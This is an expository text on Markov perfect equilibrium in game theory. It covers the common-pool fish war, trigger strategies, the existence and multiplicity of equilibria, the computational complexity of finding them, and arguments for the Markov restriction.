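As with wealth in the earlier savings example, multiplying the stock by *k* multiplies every possible catch by *k*, which adds (log *k*)/(1 − δ) to each player's total payoff. Each player therefore values a stock *x* at (log *x*)/(1 − δ) plus a constant.

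Now suppose that an amount *R* is available, and someone has to decide how much of it to catch and how much to leave. Apart from constants, they maximise

log *c* + [δ/(1 − δ)] log(*R* − *c*).

Setting the derivative to zero gives *c* = (1 − δ)*R*. We call this the saving rule, because it means catching the share 1 − δ of what is available and leaving the share δ. The whole stock is available to the players together, so their total use at the joint optimum is 1 − δ of the stock. With δ = 0.9, this is 10% for any number of players.

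### Plans fixed by date

An open-loop strategy fixes a player's catch for each date in advance, so it does not react to the stock or to the other players. An open-loop equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in such strategies.

A fish left in the water at the start becomes *a*ᵗ fish by period *t*, so a catch of *c*ₜ in period *t* uses up *c*ₜ/*a*ᵗ of the initial stock. If the others' plans are fixed, they use up a fixed part of the initial stock, and the rest is a budget *b* that one player can spread over time. With logarithmic payoffs, it is best to spend the budget in proportion to the weights 1, δ, δ² and so on:

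*c*ₜ/*a*ᵗ = (1 − δ)δᵗ*b*.

If each player has the budget *x*₀/*n*, where *x*₀ is the initial stock, the total catch in period *t* is (1 − δ)(δ*a*)ᵗ*x*₀, the same as in the joint optimum. Amir and Nannerup (2006) derived this result for two players under Levhari and Mirman's growth law in *Information Structure and the Tragedy of the Commons in Resource Extraction*. Selfish players reach the optimum because nobody else can take the fish they save. Amir and Nannerup also explain that the plans remain a Nash equilibrium if players may react to the stock or to the whole history. A player facing fixed plans gains nothing by reacting, as long as growth is not random.

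But the plans are not subgame perfect. Take two players, δ = 0.9, *a* = 1 and an initial stock of 1. Each plans to catch 0.05 now and 10% less in each later period. Suppose player 1 catches 0.15 in the first period instead. The remaining stock is then 0.8, but the remaining planned catches total 0.9. If both players kept to their plans, the stock would run out 21 periods later. Player 2 could avoid this by cutting each of its later catches by two ninths, so keeping to the plan is not a best reply after the deviation.

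Amir and Nannerup call the open-loop equilibrium subgame perfect, but this is true only along the equilibrium path, where what remains of each player's plan is still a best reply to what remains of the others' plans. They also suggest that a regulator could make countries submit catch plans for many years ahead and penalise deviations. Enforcement would remove the problem of what happens after a deviation, but the countries would still have to agree on how to divide the initial stock. Any division gives an open-loop equilibrium, because each player's best reply is to use whatever the others leave. If two countries each planned to use 60% of the stock, they would exhaust it.

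The result also depends on players affecting each other only through the stock. Amir and Nannerup point out that it fails if the players also compete in the same market. Open-loop play can even do worse than Markov play. In a nonlinear model with three players, *Solving Nash Equilibria in Nonlinear Differential Games for Common-Pool Resources* (2025) reports a steady state of 4.65 under cooperation, about 4.7 when players respond to the current state, and 5.80 when they use open-loop plans.

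### Shares of the current stock

The open-loop plans cannot be repaired by having every player always take (1 − δ)/*n* of the current stock. The path would be the same, and the players would automatically cut their catches after a deviation, but these strategies are not a Nash equilibrium.

With two players and δ = 0.9, each would take 5% of the stock. If player 2 does so, 95% of the stock is available to player 1 in every period. Scaling the stock still scales every catch player 1 could make, so the saving rule applies, and player 1's best reply is to take 10% of that 95%, or 9.5%. With ten players, each should take 1%, but if nine of them do, the tenth's best reply is to take 9.1%.

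In a Markov perfect equilibrium, every player's share has to be a best reply. If each takes the share *m*, the others leave 1 − (*n* − 1)*m*, and the saving rule requires

*m* = (1 − δ)[1 − (*n* − 1)*m*], which gives *m* = (1 − δ)/(*n* − (*n* − 1)δ).

With δ = 0.9, each player takes 1/(*n* + 9) of the stock. Two players take one eleventh each, or 18.2% in total. Ten players take one nineteenth each, or 52.6% in total. The total is almost three times as large, even though each player takes a smaller share.

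Saving is less worthwhile when there are more players, because the others take part of whatever a player saves. If one player leaves an extra fish, a single rival takes 9% of the resulting stock next period, while nine rivals take 47%. Ten players with δ = 0.9 use the stock as fast as a single owner with a discount factor of 9/19, or about 0.47. *Comparing Open-Loop with Markov Equilibria in a Class of Differential Games* finds a similar relationship in continuous time, where a Markov equilibrium with linear strategies follows the path of an open-loop equilibrium with a different discount rate.

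More patience does not close the gap in relative terms. With δ = 0.99, the optimum is to take 1% of the stock, but ten players together take 9.2%. As δ approaches 1, total use approaches *n* times the optimum.

Overuse can decide whether the resource survives, as Amir and Nannerup point out. Suppose the remaining fish grow by 20% each period and δ = 0.9. The stock then grows by 8% per period at the joint optimum. In the Markov equilibrium, it shrinks by 1.8% per period with two players and by 43% with ten. (The published paper attaches its two growth equations to the wrong cases.)

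Under Levhari and Mirman's growth law with α below 1, the stock settles at a positive level instead. With α = 1/2, δ = 0.9 and an unfished level of 1, the stock settles at 0.45 at the joint optimum, at 0.29 with two Markov players and at 0.08 with ten. The Markov players take a larger share of a much smaller stock, so their total long-run catch is lower than at the joint optimum, by 17% with two players and 72% with ten.

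The same shares also emerge from backward induction. In the last period of a finite game, everyone claims the whole stock and gets 1/*n* of it. With *k* further periods to come, each player takes

1/(*n* + δ + δ² + … + δᵏ).

For two players and δ = 0.9, this gives 50% in the last period, 34.5% in the one before and 27.0% in the one before that. The share approaches 9.1% as the horizon gets longer. Levhari and Mirman found their equilibrium by taking this kind of limit. *A note on an equilibrium in the great fish war game* (Nowak, 2006) proves that the finite-horizon equilibria converge to an equilibrium of the infinite game.

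### Returning to the optimum with threats

Players can use the Markov equilibrium as a punishment. *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game* (Cave, 1987) studied fish-war agreements in which players switch to this memoryless equilibrium if anyone breaks the agreement. In our version, each player takes (1 − δ)/*n* of the stock as long as everyone has done so, and otherwise takes the Markov share forever.

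To check this, let the initial stock be 1 and *a* = 1. (Another growth factor would add the same amount to the value of every plan.) If a player takes the share *s* in every period and all players together leave the share *L*, the player's catches are *s*, *sL*, *sL*² and so on. Their total value is

log *s*/(1 − δ) + δ log *L*/(1 − δ)²,

which is 10 log *s* + 90 log *L* when δ = 0.9. With two players who cooperate, *s* = 0.05 and *L* = 0.9, so complying is worth −39.4. The numbers are negative because every catch is below 1, and only the differences between them matter.

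After a player deviates, the others take their Markov shares forever, and the deviator can do no better than to take the same share. The saving rule again gives the best deviation, which is to take 9.5% of the stock with two players and 9.1% with ten.

| δ = 0.9, stock 1, *a* = 1 | Two players | Ten players |
|---|---|---|
| Total use at the optimum | 10% | 10% |
| Total use in the Markov equilibrium | 18.2% | 52.6% |
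| Value of complying with the agreement | −39.4 | −55.5 |
| Value of the best deviation | −41.6 | −91.2 |
| Value of Markov play from the start | −42.0 | −96.7 |

Complying is better in both cases. Deviating later changes both values by the same amount, because only the stock differs. Markov play is an equilibrium from every stock level, so the punishment is credible and the strategies are subgame perfect.

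A deviator's immediate gain is larger with more players, because the agreed share is smaller. It is log(9.5/5) = 0.64 with two players and log(9.1/1) = 2.21 with ten. But the later loss rises much faster, from 2.80 to 37.9, because more players would overuse the stock more heavily without an agreement. Markov play from the start is as bad as losing 23% of every cooperative catch with two players, and 98% with ten.

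At lower discount factors, the agreement can fail. Subtracting the two values shows that complying is at least as good as deviating if

δ log[1 + (*n* − 1)(1 − δ)] ≥ (1 − δ) log[1 + (*n* − 1)δ].

To solve this, divide both sides by δ(1 − δ). The left side becomes *f*(1 − δ) and the right side *f*(δ), where *f*(*z*) = log[1 + (*n* − 1)*z*]/*z*. This function falls as *z* rises, because the logarithm rises less and less steeply. The condition therefore holds exactly when 1 − δ ≤ δ, that is, when δ ≥ 1/2. The threshold is the same for two players as for a thousand. (Amir and Nannerup's printed condition for two players has a sign error. With linear growth, it would wrongly imply that the optimum can be sustained at every δ.)

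### What the threat depends on

This result assumes that everyone notices a deviation. Players do not need to see individual catches, because growth is not random and they can calculate the total catch from the next period's stock. They also do not need to know who deviated, because the punishment affects everyone.

If growth varied by chance, however, players could mistake a bad season for a deviation, because the best deviation by one of ten players leaves the next stock only 9% lower than it should be. This mistake would start a punishment as bad for every player as losing 98% of the catch.

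The logarithm also matters because it makes very small catches extremely bad, so the punishment can become harsher without limit as the number of players grows. If the players cared about money instead, a player could lose at most their share of the cooperative profit. Suppose the fishery earned a total profit of 1 per period under an agreement and nothing after a deviation. With δ = 0.9, each player's share would be worth 10/*n*, so cooperation would fail with more than ten players if a deviator could take one period's entire profit.

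Hannesson (1997) reaches a similar conclusion in *Fishing as a Supergame*, using a model with fishing costs. When fish move freely between the players' waters, threats can support cooperation only among a fairly small number of players at reasonable discount rates. That number is sensitive to the costs and to how much they differ between players.

Players might also call off the punishment, because after a deviation all ten would be far better off returning to the agreement. That possibility makes the threat less convincing. Cave therefore also examined agreements that survive renegotiation and concluded that repeated or severe defections limit how far the players can cooperate.

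### When Markov players do not overuse the stock

The Markov equilibrium above uses constant shares, but a Markov strategy can respond to the stock in other ways. Dutta and Sundaram (1993) found a Markov perfect equilibrium that underuses the resource in games of this type, in *The Tragedy of the Commons?*. Akao and Sorger (2012) report in *On the sustainability of a common property resource* that the stock in that equilibrium converges to a level above the optimum.

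We can produce underuse in our fishery with one change. Suppose the waters hold a stock of at most 1, and the remaining fish grow by 10% per period unless they reach that limit. There are two players and δ = 0.9. At the joint optimum, the players together take 10% of the stock each period, so it shrinks by 1% per period and approaches zero.

If the stock starts at 1, both players can keep it there forever by following a different Markov strategy. When the stock is 1, each player takes 1/22 of it, which leaves just enough for it to grow back to 1. When the stock is below 1, each takes the usual Markov share of 1/11.

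A player who takes more than 1/22 causes the stock to fall below 1. The stock can then never recover, because the other player's catch would use up all the growth even if this player caught nothing. Starting from a full stock, complying is worth −30.91 and the best deviation is worth −32.97, so the strategies form a Markov perfect equilibrium. As in the two-state prisoner's dilemma, players can tell from the state that someone has deviated.

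This equilibrium preserves fish that the joint optimum would use up, so it is slightly inefficient. The optimum is worth −30.86. Dutta and Sundaram prove that Markov perfect equilibria always give suboptimal payoffs in the games they study, even when players do not overuse the resource.

The example depends on a jump in behaviour, in which each player's share doubles as soon as the stock falls below 1. Jaakkola and Wagener (2020) found that such jumps can also help players in a model of climate change. Exactly one of the model's symmetric stationary Markov perfect equilibria has strategies without jumps, and players do better in all the others.

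Other equilibria involve the overuse usually expected of a shared resource. Sorger's *Markov Perfect Nash Equilibria in a Class of Resource Games* studies a standard model with a sufficiently productive resource and finds infinitely many Markov perfect equilibria in which players overuse it. In some of these, the stock still stays close to the efficient level for as long as we like. With enough players, fishing at the maximum possible rate is also an equilibrium.

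Theory rules out very little if we can choose the payoffs freely. Akao and Sorger start from almost any rule for how the stock changes over time and construct a game in which that rule describes a Markov perfect equilibrium. The rule must have a limit, *L*, on how much the next stock changes per unit change in the current stock, and their construction works for discount factors up to 1/*L*². If *L* = 2, for example, the discount factor can be at most 1/4. Players in these games may care about the stock itself as well as their own catches. The Markov restriction alone therefore does not imply overuse, and predicting it requires evidence about payoffs and growth.

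## Does a Markov perfect equilibrium exist, is it unique, and can it be found?

Akao and Sorger start from a rule of behaviour and construct payoffs that make it an equilibrium. Economists usually know the payoffs and need to find the equilibrium. Fink and Takahashi proved that a finite game with discounting has at least one stationary Markov perfect equilibrium, but it may have many, and computing even one can be impractical.

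### Existence with finitely many states

Deng, Mguni and colleagues (2021), in *On the Complexity of Computing Markov Perfect Equilibrium in General-Sum Stochastic Games*, prove existence with a map like the one in Nash's 1951 proof. A slightly simpler version starts from any stationary profile. Let *V*ᵢ(*s*) be player *i*'s value in state *s*, and let the action value *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) be what the player gets by choosing *a* once in state *s* and then following the profile. The gain from *a* is *G*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) = max(0, *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *V*ᵢ(*s*)).

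1. For a given profile, the Bellman equations are linear, with one equation and one unknown per state. They have exactly one solution because δ is below 1, and a small change in the profile changes the solution only slightly.
2. Replace each probability *x*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) with [*x*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) + *G*ᵢ(*s*, *a*)] / [1 + the sum of *G*ᵢ(*s*, *b*) over all actions *b*]. This shifts play towards actions with a gain. The map is continuous, so by Brouwer's theorem it leaves some profile unchanged.
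3. At that profile, *V*ᵢ(*s*) is the average of the action values that the player's mixture produces. At least one action in the mixture is therefore no better than average and has zero gain. Its probability stays the same only if the denominator is 1, so no action in that state has a gain.
4. This holds for every player in every state, so no one-shot deviation pays and the profile is Markov perfect.

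Barakat and colleagues show that an equilibrium also exists in games where a player may care about how often play visits each state, such as when a team of robots has to cover an area evenly. They first find a Nash equilibrium for starting distributions that give every state positive probability. Then they let the probability of starting in a single state approach 1, and the limiting strategies are optimal from that state too.

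Maskin and Tirole obtain Markov perfect equilibria as limits of equilibria of finite games. If we cut the game off after *T* periods, we can solve it by backward induction, because Nash's theorem gives an equilibrium of the one-period game in each state at each date. The probabilities with which players choose their actions lie between 0 and 1, so we can choose a sequence of growing horizons *T* along which they all converge. If a one-shot deviation gained *g* > 0 in the limit, it would gain at least *g*/2 in a long enough finite game in the sequence, because discounting makes the missing periods negligible. But no deviation gains in the finite games, so the limit is Markov perfect. However, its strategies may depend on the date, and in some games they must.

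### Taking turns does not remove the need to randomise

In a finite game tree where players move one at a time, backward induction always finds an equilibrium in which no player randomises. *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*, by Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman, gives a game with two players, two states and two actions that has no such equilibrium in stationary strategies. Player 1 moves in state 1, player 2 moves in state 2, and δ is 3/4.

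| State and mover | Action | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, player 1 | Keep | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, player 1 | Send | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 2, player 2 | Keep | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2, player 2 | Send | 0 | 0 | 1 |

No combination of fixed actions is an equilibrium. Either player can get 4 by always keeping the move. If player 2 always keeps, player 1 prefers to send, which is worth 0.75 × 12 = 9. But if player 1 always sends, player 2 prefers to send as well, which is worth about 5.1. If player 2 always sends, player 1 gets nothing from sending and so prefers to keep. And if player 1 always keeps, player 2 prefers to keep too.

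In the only stationary equilibrium, both players are indifferent. Player 1 gets 4 from keeping, so sending must also be worth 4, which requires player 1's value in state 2 to be 4/0.75 = 16/3. If player 2 sends with probability *q*, that value is 7(1 − *q*) + 3*q*, so *q* = 5/12. The same calculation for player 2 shows that player 1 sends with probability 2/3.

With a finite horizon, the players never need to randomise. Backward induction gives the following actions, counted from the end of the game:

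| Periods left | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 in state 1 | Keep | Send | Send | Keep | Keep |
| Player 2 in state 2 | Keep | Keep | Send | Send | Keep |

The pattern repeats every five periods, starting again with six periods left, however long the game is. For the infinite game, Maskin and Tirole's limit therefore gives an equilibrium in which players go through the table from right to left repeatedly. It is Markov perfect but not stationary. Zinkevich and colleagues call such a profile a cyclic equilibrium.

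Value iteration, the standard method for one-person problems, starts from a guess at the values, finds the best actions, updates the values and repeats. If the first guess is zero, this is the same calculation as backward induction, so in this game it goes round the cycle and never reaches the stationary equilibrium. Zinkevich and colleagues tested several variants on random games with ten states, two players and three actions each. In 26% of the games, none of the variants converged to a stationary equilibrium. One variant found a cycle about 99% of the time.

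Even correct action values may not be enough to find the equilibrium. *Multiagent Value Iteration in Markov Games* (Greenwald, Littman and Zinkevich, 2005) raises two of player 1's payoffs, from 0 to 1 for sending and from 3 to 4 when player 2 keeps. Player 2's equilibrium probability of sending rises from 5/12 to 3/4, but all the action values stay the same, so an algorithm that stores only action values cannot distinguish the two games.

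### Infinitely many states

A game with a continuum of states may have no stationary equilibrium, even if it has finitely many players and actions. Levy (2013), in *Discounted Stochastic Games with No Stationary Nash Equilibrium*, constructs such a game in which players move one at a time and nothing is random except possibly their own choices.

In a simplified version, the state is an infinite sequence of plus and minus signs, and each player chooses Left or Right. A player wants to match the next player's choice if the first sign is plus, and to choose the opposite if it is minus. The first sign then drops off the sequence, and the next player faces the remaining signs.

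Suppose fair coin tosses determined the signs. Whatever signs follow, the first is equally likely to be plus or minus, so under a stationary strategy players choose Left half the time. Someone who knows the first 1,000 signs knows whether today's action matches the action 1,000 periods later. But that later action depends only on later signs, so given what they know, today's action is still equally likely to be Left or Right. No strategy regular enough to have a well-defined expected payoff can behave this way, because we could predict its actions almost perfectly from enough of the first signs.

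Levy's full construction also rules out equilibria in randomised strategies. A finite group of players takes turns, and the group is large enough that the payoffs from a player's next turn hardly matter. Whatever mixture the next player uses, the current player strictly prefers one action in at least one of the two possible preceding states. The game has no approximate stationary equilibrium either, and it has no Markov perfect equilibrium even if strategies can depend on the date. Equilibria that use the whole history do exist, so the failure comes from the Markov restriction.

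Economists often avoid this kind of game by assuming enough noise in the transitions. Formally, they assume a fixed distribution over states such that any set of states with zero probability under it also has zero probability of coming next, whatever the players do. Approximate stationary equilibria then exist, but exact ones may not. Levy's 2013 paper gave a second example to prove this, but Andrew McLennan found a serious error in the example. *Corrigendum to "Discounted Stochastic Games with No Stationary Nash Equilibrium"* (Levy and McLennan, 2015) replaces it with an eight-player game that has no stationary equilibrium at any positive discount factor.

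In the new game, the state is a number between 0 and 1 that rises until play stops at 1. The expected future payoffs of two players, weighted by the distance left to 1, must approach zero as the state approaches 1. But in any stationary equilibrium, the other players' choices would push this pair further from zero as the state rises. This is a contradiction, so no stationary equilibrium exists. The payoffs depend on the state through an extremely jagged function, like a Brownian path, which ensures that the players who steer the process are almost never indifferent.

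*Stationary Markov Perfect Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games* explains why the usual proof of existence fails. Once we fix the values of future states, the players face a one-period game in each state. That game may have equilibria with payoffs of 1 and 3 but none with a payoff of 2, and the standard fixed-point theorem does not allow such gaps. Choosing between the two equilibria with a public coin toss would give an average payoff of 2. A random component of the next state, such as a demand shock, can have the same effect if past states and actions have only a limited influence on it. If the shock is equally likely to be high or low, players can use one equilibrium after a high shock and the other after a low one. The paper proves existence under a general condition of this kind, which allows the distribution of demand shocks to depend on discrete events such as a firm's entry.

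Other conditions restrict how players affect one another:

- Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2021), in *Stationary Markov Nash equilibria for nonzero-sum constrained ARAT Markov games*, assume enough noise and that each player's action makes a separate, additive contribution to payoffs and transition probabilities.
- Balbus, Reffett and Woźny (2014), in *A constructive study of Markov equilibria in stochastic games with strategic complementarities*, study games in which higher actions by some players make higher actions more attractive to others. They prove existence and compute the least and greatest equilibria by successive approximation.
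- *General-Sum Markov Games with Borel Spaces* (2024) gives conditions under which an equilibrium of a finite approximation is nearly an equilibrium of the original game.

Existence can also depend on discounting. If players care about their long-run average payoff instead, even two players with directly opposed interests may have no stationary strategies that are close to optimal, as *A Stay-in-a-Set Game without a Stationary Equilibrium* (2019) points out.

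### Several equilibria, but usually finitely many

Earlier we found two Markov perfect equilibria of the two-state prisoner's dilemma with δ = 0.9. If the players can randomise, the game has five stationary equilibria in which both players use the same strategy.

| Probability of cooperating in the good state | Probability of cooperating in the bad state | Value from the good state | Value from the bad state |
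|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.61 | 0 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 20 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 20 | 18.8 |

In the last two equilibria, a player in the bad state gives up 1 by cooperating but may help to restore the good state. If the other player cooperates with probability *q*, the value of the bad state is 20*q*, so a player is indifferent between cooperating and not when 0.9*q*(20 − 20*q*) = 1, which holds when *q* is about 0.06 or 0.94. The expected payoff of players who start in the bad state therefore ranges from 0 to 18.8, depending on which equilibrium they play.

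Models of real industries can also have several equilibria. In 2010, David Besanko and three co-authors modeled two firms whose costs fall as they gain experience and rise as they forget. When firms both learn and forget, the model can have equilibria with different prices and degrees of market dominance. If firms never forget, the equilibrium is unique. Forgetting lets firms return to earlier states, so their expectations about what would happen there can become self-fulfilling.

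Hans Haller and Roger Lagunoff proved in 2000 that, for almost all payoffs, a finite stochastic game has finitely many stationary Markov perfect equilibria. Each probability that a player can adjust has its own indifference condition, as the equation for *q* illustrates, so there are as many equations as unknowns and the solutions are normally isolated points. Ulrich Doraszelski and Juan Escobar showed in 2010 that these equilibria usually also survive small changes in payoffs. They used this result to justify randomised choices by purification, which explains them as the effect of small private shocks.

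The number of equilibria can be finite but very large. Suppose there are ten states, each with a one-period game that has three equilibria, and the players' actions do not affect which state comes next. The players can then play any of the three equilibria in each state, regardless of which they play in the others, so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 stationary equilibria. If strategies may also depend on the date, there are infinitely many, because the players can switch between equilibria from one date to the next in any pattern.

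A further restriction sometimes leaves only one equilibrium. *Entry, Exit, and Technological Progress in Markov-Perfect Duopoly* (2026) considers "natural" equilibria, in which a more profitable firm never leaves the market before a less profitable rival. The paper shows that the natural equilibrium is essentially unique when firms choose whether to stay in the market but not how much to invest, and it gives an algorithm that always finds this equilibrium. If both firms randomise between leaving and staying, staying must be worth zero, the same as leaving, so the algorithm needs no further calculation to find their values.

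### The number of states

If 20 firms each have one of 10 quality levels, there are 10²⁰ possible states. A computer that processed a billion states per second would need more than 3,000 years to go through them once.

If the firms differ only in quality and use the same strategy, we only need to know how many firms are at each level. The number of states is then the number of ways to arrange 20 firms and the 9 dividers between the 10 quality levels in a row, which is 29!/(20! × 9!) = 10,015,005. A firm also has to know its own level, which gives 69,069,000 combinations of that level and the distribution of the other firms. That is manageable, but working out what happens next still takes a lot of computation. If each firm's quality can fall, stay the same or rise, a single state has 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, combinations of changes before we group identical firms.

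Ariel Pakes and Paul McGuire published an algorithm in 2001 that reduces this computation by simulating play and updating only the states that the simulation visits. But its value estimates may be inaccurate in states it rarely visits, and a Markov perfect equilibrium requires best replies in those states too. Another approach models each player as responding to averages across rivals instead of to individual rivals.

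### Why finding an equilibrium can be hard

Even if a game has few states, finding an equilibrium may take a long time. Computer scientists call a method efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. They use a class of problems called PPAD to describe how hard it is to find equilibria. Every problem in this class has a solution, but finding one may be hard.

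The standard PPAD problem, End of the Line, involves a huge collection of points, some joined into paths by arrows, with at most one arrow into each point and at most one out. A short program computes the neighbours of any point. We are given one end of a path and have to find another end, of that path or any other. One must exist because the path we start on has to end somewhere. But with 100-digit binary labels there are 2¹⁰⁰ points, so following the path could take too long to be practical. A problem is PPAD-hard if an efficient method for it would give one for every problem in PPAD, and PPAD-complete if it is also in PPAD.

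A one-period game is a stochastic game with one state and a discount factor of zero. Finding a Nash equilibrium of such a game is PPAD-complete, so finding a Markov perfect equilibrium is at least as hard. Deng and colleagues prove that finding an approximate Markov perfect equilibrium is also in PPAD, so it is no harder in this sense. Their proof turns the search for an unchanged profile into a search for the end of a path.

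This leaves open the case of games in which players take turns, because a turn-based game with only one state is just one person's decision. *The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford, 2022) shows that finding a stationary equilibrium in turn-based games is still PPAD-hard with many players. Backward induction solves the same games efficiently if the horizon is finite, or if it is infinite but players may condition their actions on the date and δ is not too close to 1. The difficulty in these games therefore comes from requiring players to behave the same way in a given state at every date. The paper also identifies an easy case, in which each player receives payoffs at only one state, which that player controls, and these payoffs all have the same sign.

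Daskalakis and colleagues proved hardness for turn-based games with only two players and δ = 1/2. The result depends on the kind of equilibrium:

- **Perfect equilibria.** Finding a stationary profile in which no player can gain more than some fixed ε from any state is PPAD-hard.
- **Equilibria from a given starting distribution.** With *S* states, the problem is PPAD-hard if the permitted average gain is as small as *c*/*S*, for some fixed *c*. For a fixed ε, it is PPAD-hard only if a further conjecture holds.

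If the *S* starting states are equally likely and the average gain is at most *c*/*S*, the gain from any one state is at most *c*, so the profile is also approximately perfect. If the permitted average gain stays fixed as *S* grows, players may play poorly in a small share of the states. The conjecture says roughly that problems in PPAD stay hard even when a solution is allowed to violate a small share of the requirements. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), the result for non-perfect equilibria still depended on this conjecture.

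Hansen and Nie (2025) show in *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* that finding an exact Markov perfect equilibrium of a two-player turn-based game is PPAD-complete. If all the numbers in the game are fractions, at least one equilibrium has only fractions as probabilities, so a computer can write it down exactly. Approximate equilibria are also hard to find if the permitted gain from changing strategy is below about 0.0006 on a payoff scale from 0 to 1.

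With three players, exact fractions may not exist. Hansen and Nie arrange three players in a ring, where each can either stop the game or pass the move on. In one version of the game, each player passes with probability of about 0.919 in the only stationary equilibrium, and the exact value involves √2. (When players move at the same time, two are enough. The 0.61 in the two-state dilemma is 1/√2.7.)

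The problem is harder still with four players. The fourth player chooses between a fixed payoff and entering several of these three-player rings, whose values involve different square roots. The correct choice depends on whether a sum of square roots, such as √5 + √11 + √23, is above a given whole number. The two can be so close that comparing them may take a great many decimal places. An efficient method for finding exact equilibria with four players would therefore also have to make this comparison efficiently.

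### What the algorithms find

Asking for a weaker equilibrium does not always avoid these results. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a combination of actions, and no player gains by deciding in advance to ignore the mediator. These equilibria are easy to compute in one-period games, but finding a stationary one in a stochastic game is as hard as finding a stationary Nash equilibrium in a turn-based game, because the two coincide when only one player moves at a time.

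If the mediator's recommendations may depend on the date, backward induction works again. Daskalakis and colleagues also give an algorithm that learns such an equilibrium without knowing the payoffs or transitions in advance. The number of plays it needs does not grow exponentially with the number of players. But their bound on that number contains the factor 1/(1 − δ)¹⁰, so raising δ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the bound by about ten billion. The algorithm does not guarantee good behaviour in every state, since no one can learn about states that play never reaches.

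*Iterative Schemes for Markov Perfect Equilibria* (2025) gives repeated calculations that approach a Markov perfect equilibrium when only one exists. *Value-Set Iteration* (2025) instead looks for the best correlated equilibrium, in which no player gains by disobeying a mediator's recommendations. The best outcome often requires players to remember earlier actions, as they do in tit-for-tat, so the paper does not restrict them to stationary strategies.

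| Method | Games | What it finds |
|---|---|---|
| *Entry, Exit, and Technological Progress in Markov-Perfect Duopoly* | Two firms that enter and exit | The natural Markov perfect equilibrium |
| *Iterative Schemes for Markov Perfect Equilibria* | Games with only one Markov perfect equilibrium | An approximate Markov perfect equilibrium |
| *Value-Set Iteration* | Stochastic games with many players | An optimal correlated equilibrium, not necessarily Markov |
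| Barakat and colleagues | Potential games | An approximate Nash equilibrium from a given starting distribution |

In a potential game, a single function tracks every player's gain from a change of strategy, for example when all players have the same goal. The algorithm by Barakat and colleagues adjusts each player's strategy in small steps in the direction that raises that player's payoff. It needs at most on the order of 1/ε² steps to bring every player's possible gain from changing strategy below ε.

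Making the result approximately perfect as well can take many more steps. With 1,000 equally likely starting states, guaranteeing a gain of at most 0.01 in every state requires an average gain below 0.00001. At the same rate, the algorithm would need a million times as many steps as for an average gain of 0.01.

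## Why should players ignore a past that no longer affects payoffs?

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with a discount factor of δ = 0.9, players who respond to past defections can get 20 each, while players who ignore them get 0. Markov perfect equilibrium requires players to ignore past defections. This makes many games easier for economists to solve, but the players don't benefit from that.

Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2013), in *A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Sequential Games with Finite Social Memory*, list the usual defences of assuming that players ignore a past that no longer affects payoffs. The assumption is simple, gives sharp predictions, isolates the incentives that come from payoffs, and seems realistic where elaborate coordination does not occur. They find few principled reasons based on the players' own strategic situation, and try to supply one.

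### Simplicity

Maskin and Tirole call Markov strategies "the simplest form of behavior that is consistent with rationality". One way to measure a strategy's simplicity is to count the states a machine would need to carry it out. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, always defecting takes one state and a trigger strategy takes two. When both players always defect, each saves one state but earns 20 less than if both played the trigger strategy, so a taste for simplicity would have to be very strong to explain the choice.

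Maskin and Tirole regard Markov behaviour as the opposite extreme from strategies in which players remember an event only because others do. They consider the two equally worth studying.

Even the simplest rational strategy can be very complicated. In the industry with 20 firms and 10 quality levels, a Markov strategy has to specify what a firm does for each of about 69 million combinations of its own quality and its rivals' qualities. A manager might find it easier to base decisions on a past event, such as who started the last price war.

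### Playing equivalent subgames in the same way

Maskin and Tirole's second principle, "bygones are bygones", is stronger than subgame perfection. If two subgames have the same actions and equivalent payoffs, players should play both in the same way.

Hellwig and Leininger called this subgame consistency in 1988. That year, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten included a similar condition in their theory of how to select one equilibrium in every game. They considered it "an indispensable requirement for any rational theory of equilibrium point selection" that relies on strategic considerations alone.

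The two versions differ slightly in what they treat as equivalent. Maskin and Tirole's test lets the amount added to a player's payoffs depend on what the others do in the current period, while Harsanyi and Selten allow only a single constant. But Harsanyi and Selten's version ignores the names of actions, unlike Maskin and Tirole's basic definition.

Subgame consistency follows almost automatically if each game's actions and payoffs alone determine which equilibrium is selected, because equivalent subgames then have the same solution. But when a game has several equilibria, rational players can let the past decide which one they play. The two drivers at the narrow bridge could agree that whoever waited yesterday goes first today. As long as one driver follows this rule, the other gains nothing by breaking it. Subgame consistency still excludes the rule, because the drivers face the same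 game every day and so must play it the same way.

### Minor causes

The third principle is that minor causes should have minor effects. Maskin and Tirole also use it to defend the restriction against objections based on tiny changes in payoffs. They concede that the restriction applies the principle abruptly, because an event is either part of the state or ignored entirely.

Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2012), in *A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Infinite Horizon Perfect Information Games*, give a more gradual version. Suppose past events outside the state have a small effect on payoffs. If their effect on equilibrium behaviour shrinks to zero as their effect on payoffs does, the limiting equilibrium is Markov. The proof takes only a few lines because the assumption is already close to the conclusion.

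The Markov restriction does not enforce the principle for events that are part of the state. In the fishery with a maximum stock of 1, for example, even a fall in the stock to 0.999 makes both players double their shares. The restriction permits this because the stock affects payoffs.

### Small private shocks

Bhaskar and colleagues start from Harsanyi's 1973 explanation of why players would randomise, without assuming that players value simplicity or consistency. A player who is exactly indifferent between two actions has no reason to choose them with the probabilities that an equilibrium requires. Harsanyi answered that real payoffs always include small private shocks.

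In matching pennies, for example, suppose each player slightly prefers heads or tails, with equal probability, and only that player knows which. Each plays the side they prefer. Neither chooses at random, but each faces an opponent who shows heads half the time, so neither can do better. The mixed equilibrium describes this behaviour as it appears to someone who can't see the preferences. An equilibrium is purifiable if nearby behaviour is an equilibrium of a game with small private payoff shocks of this kind.

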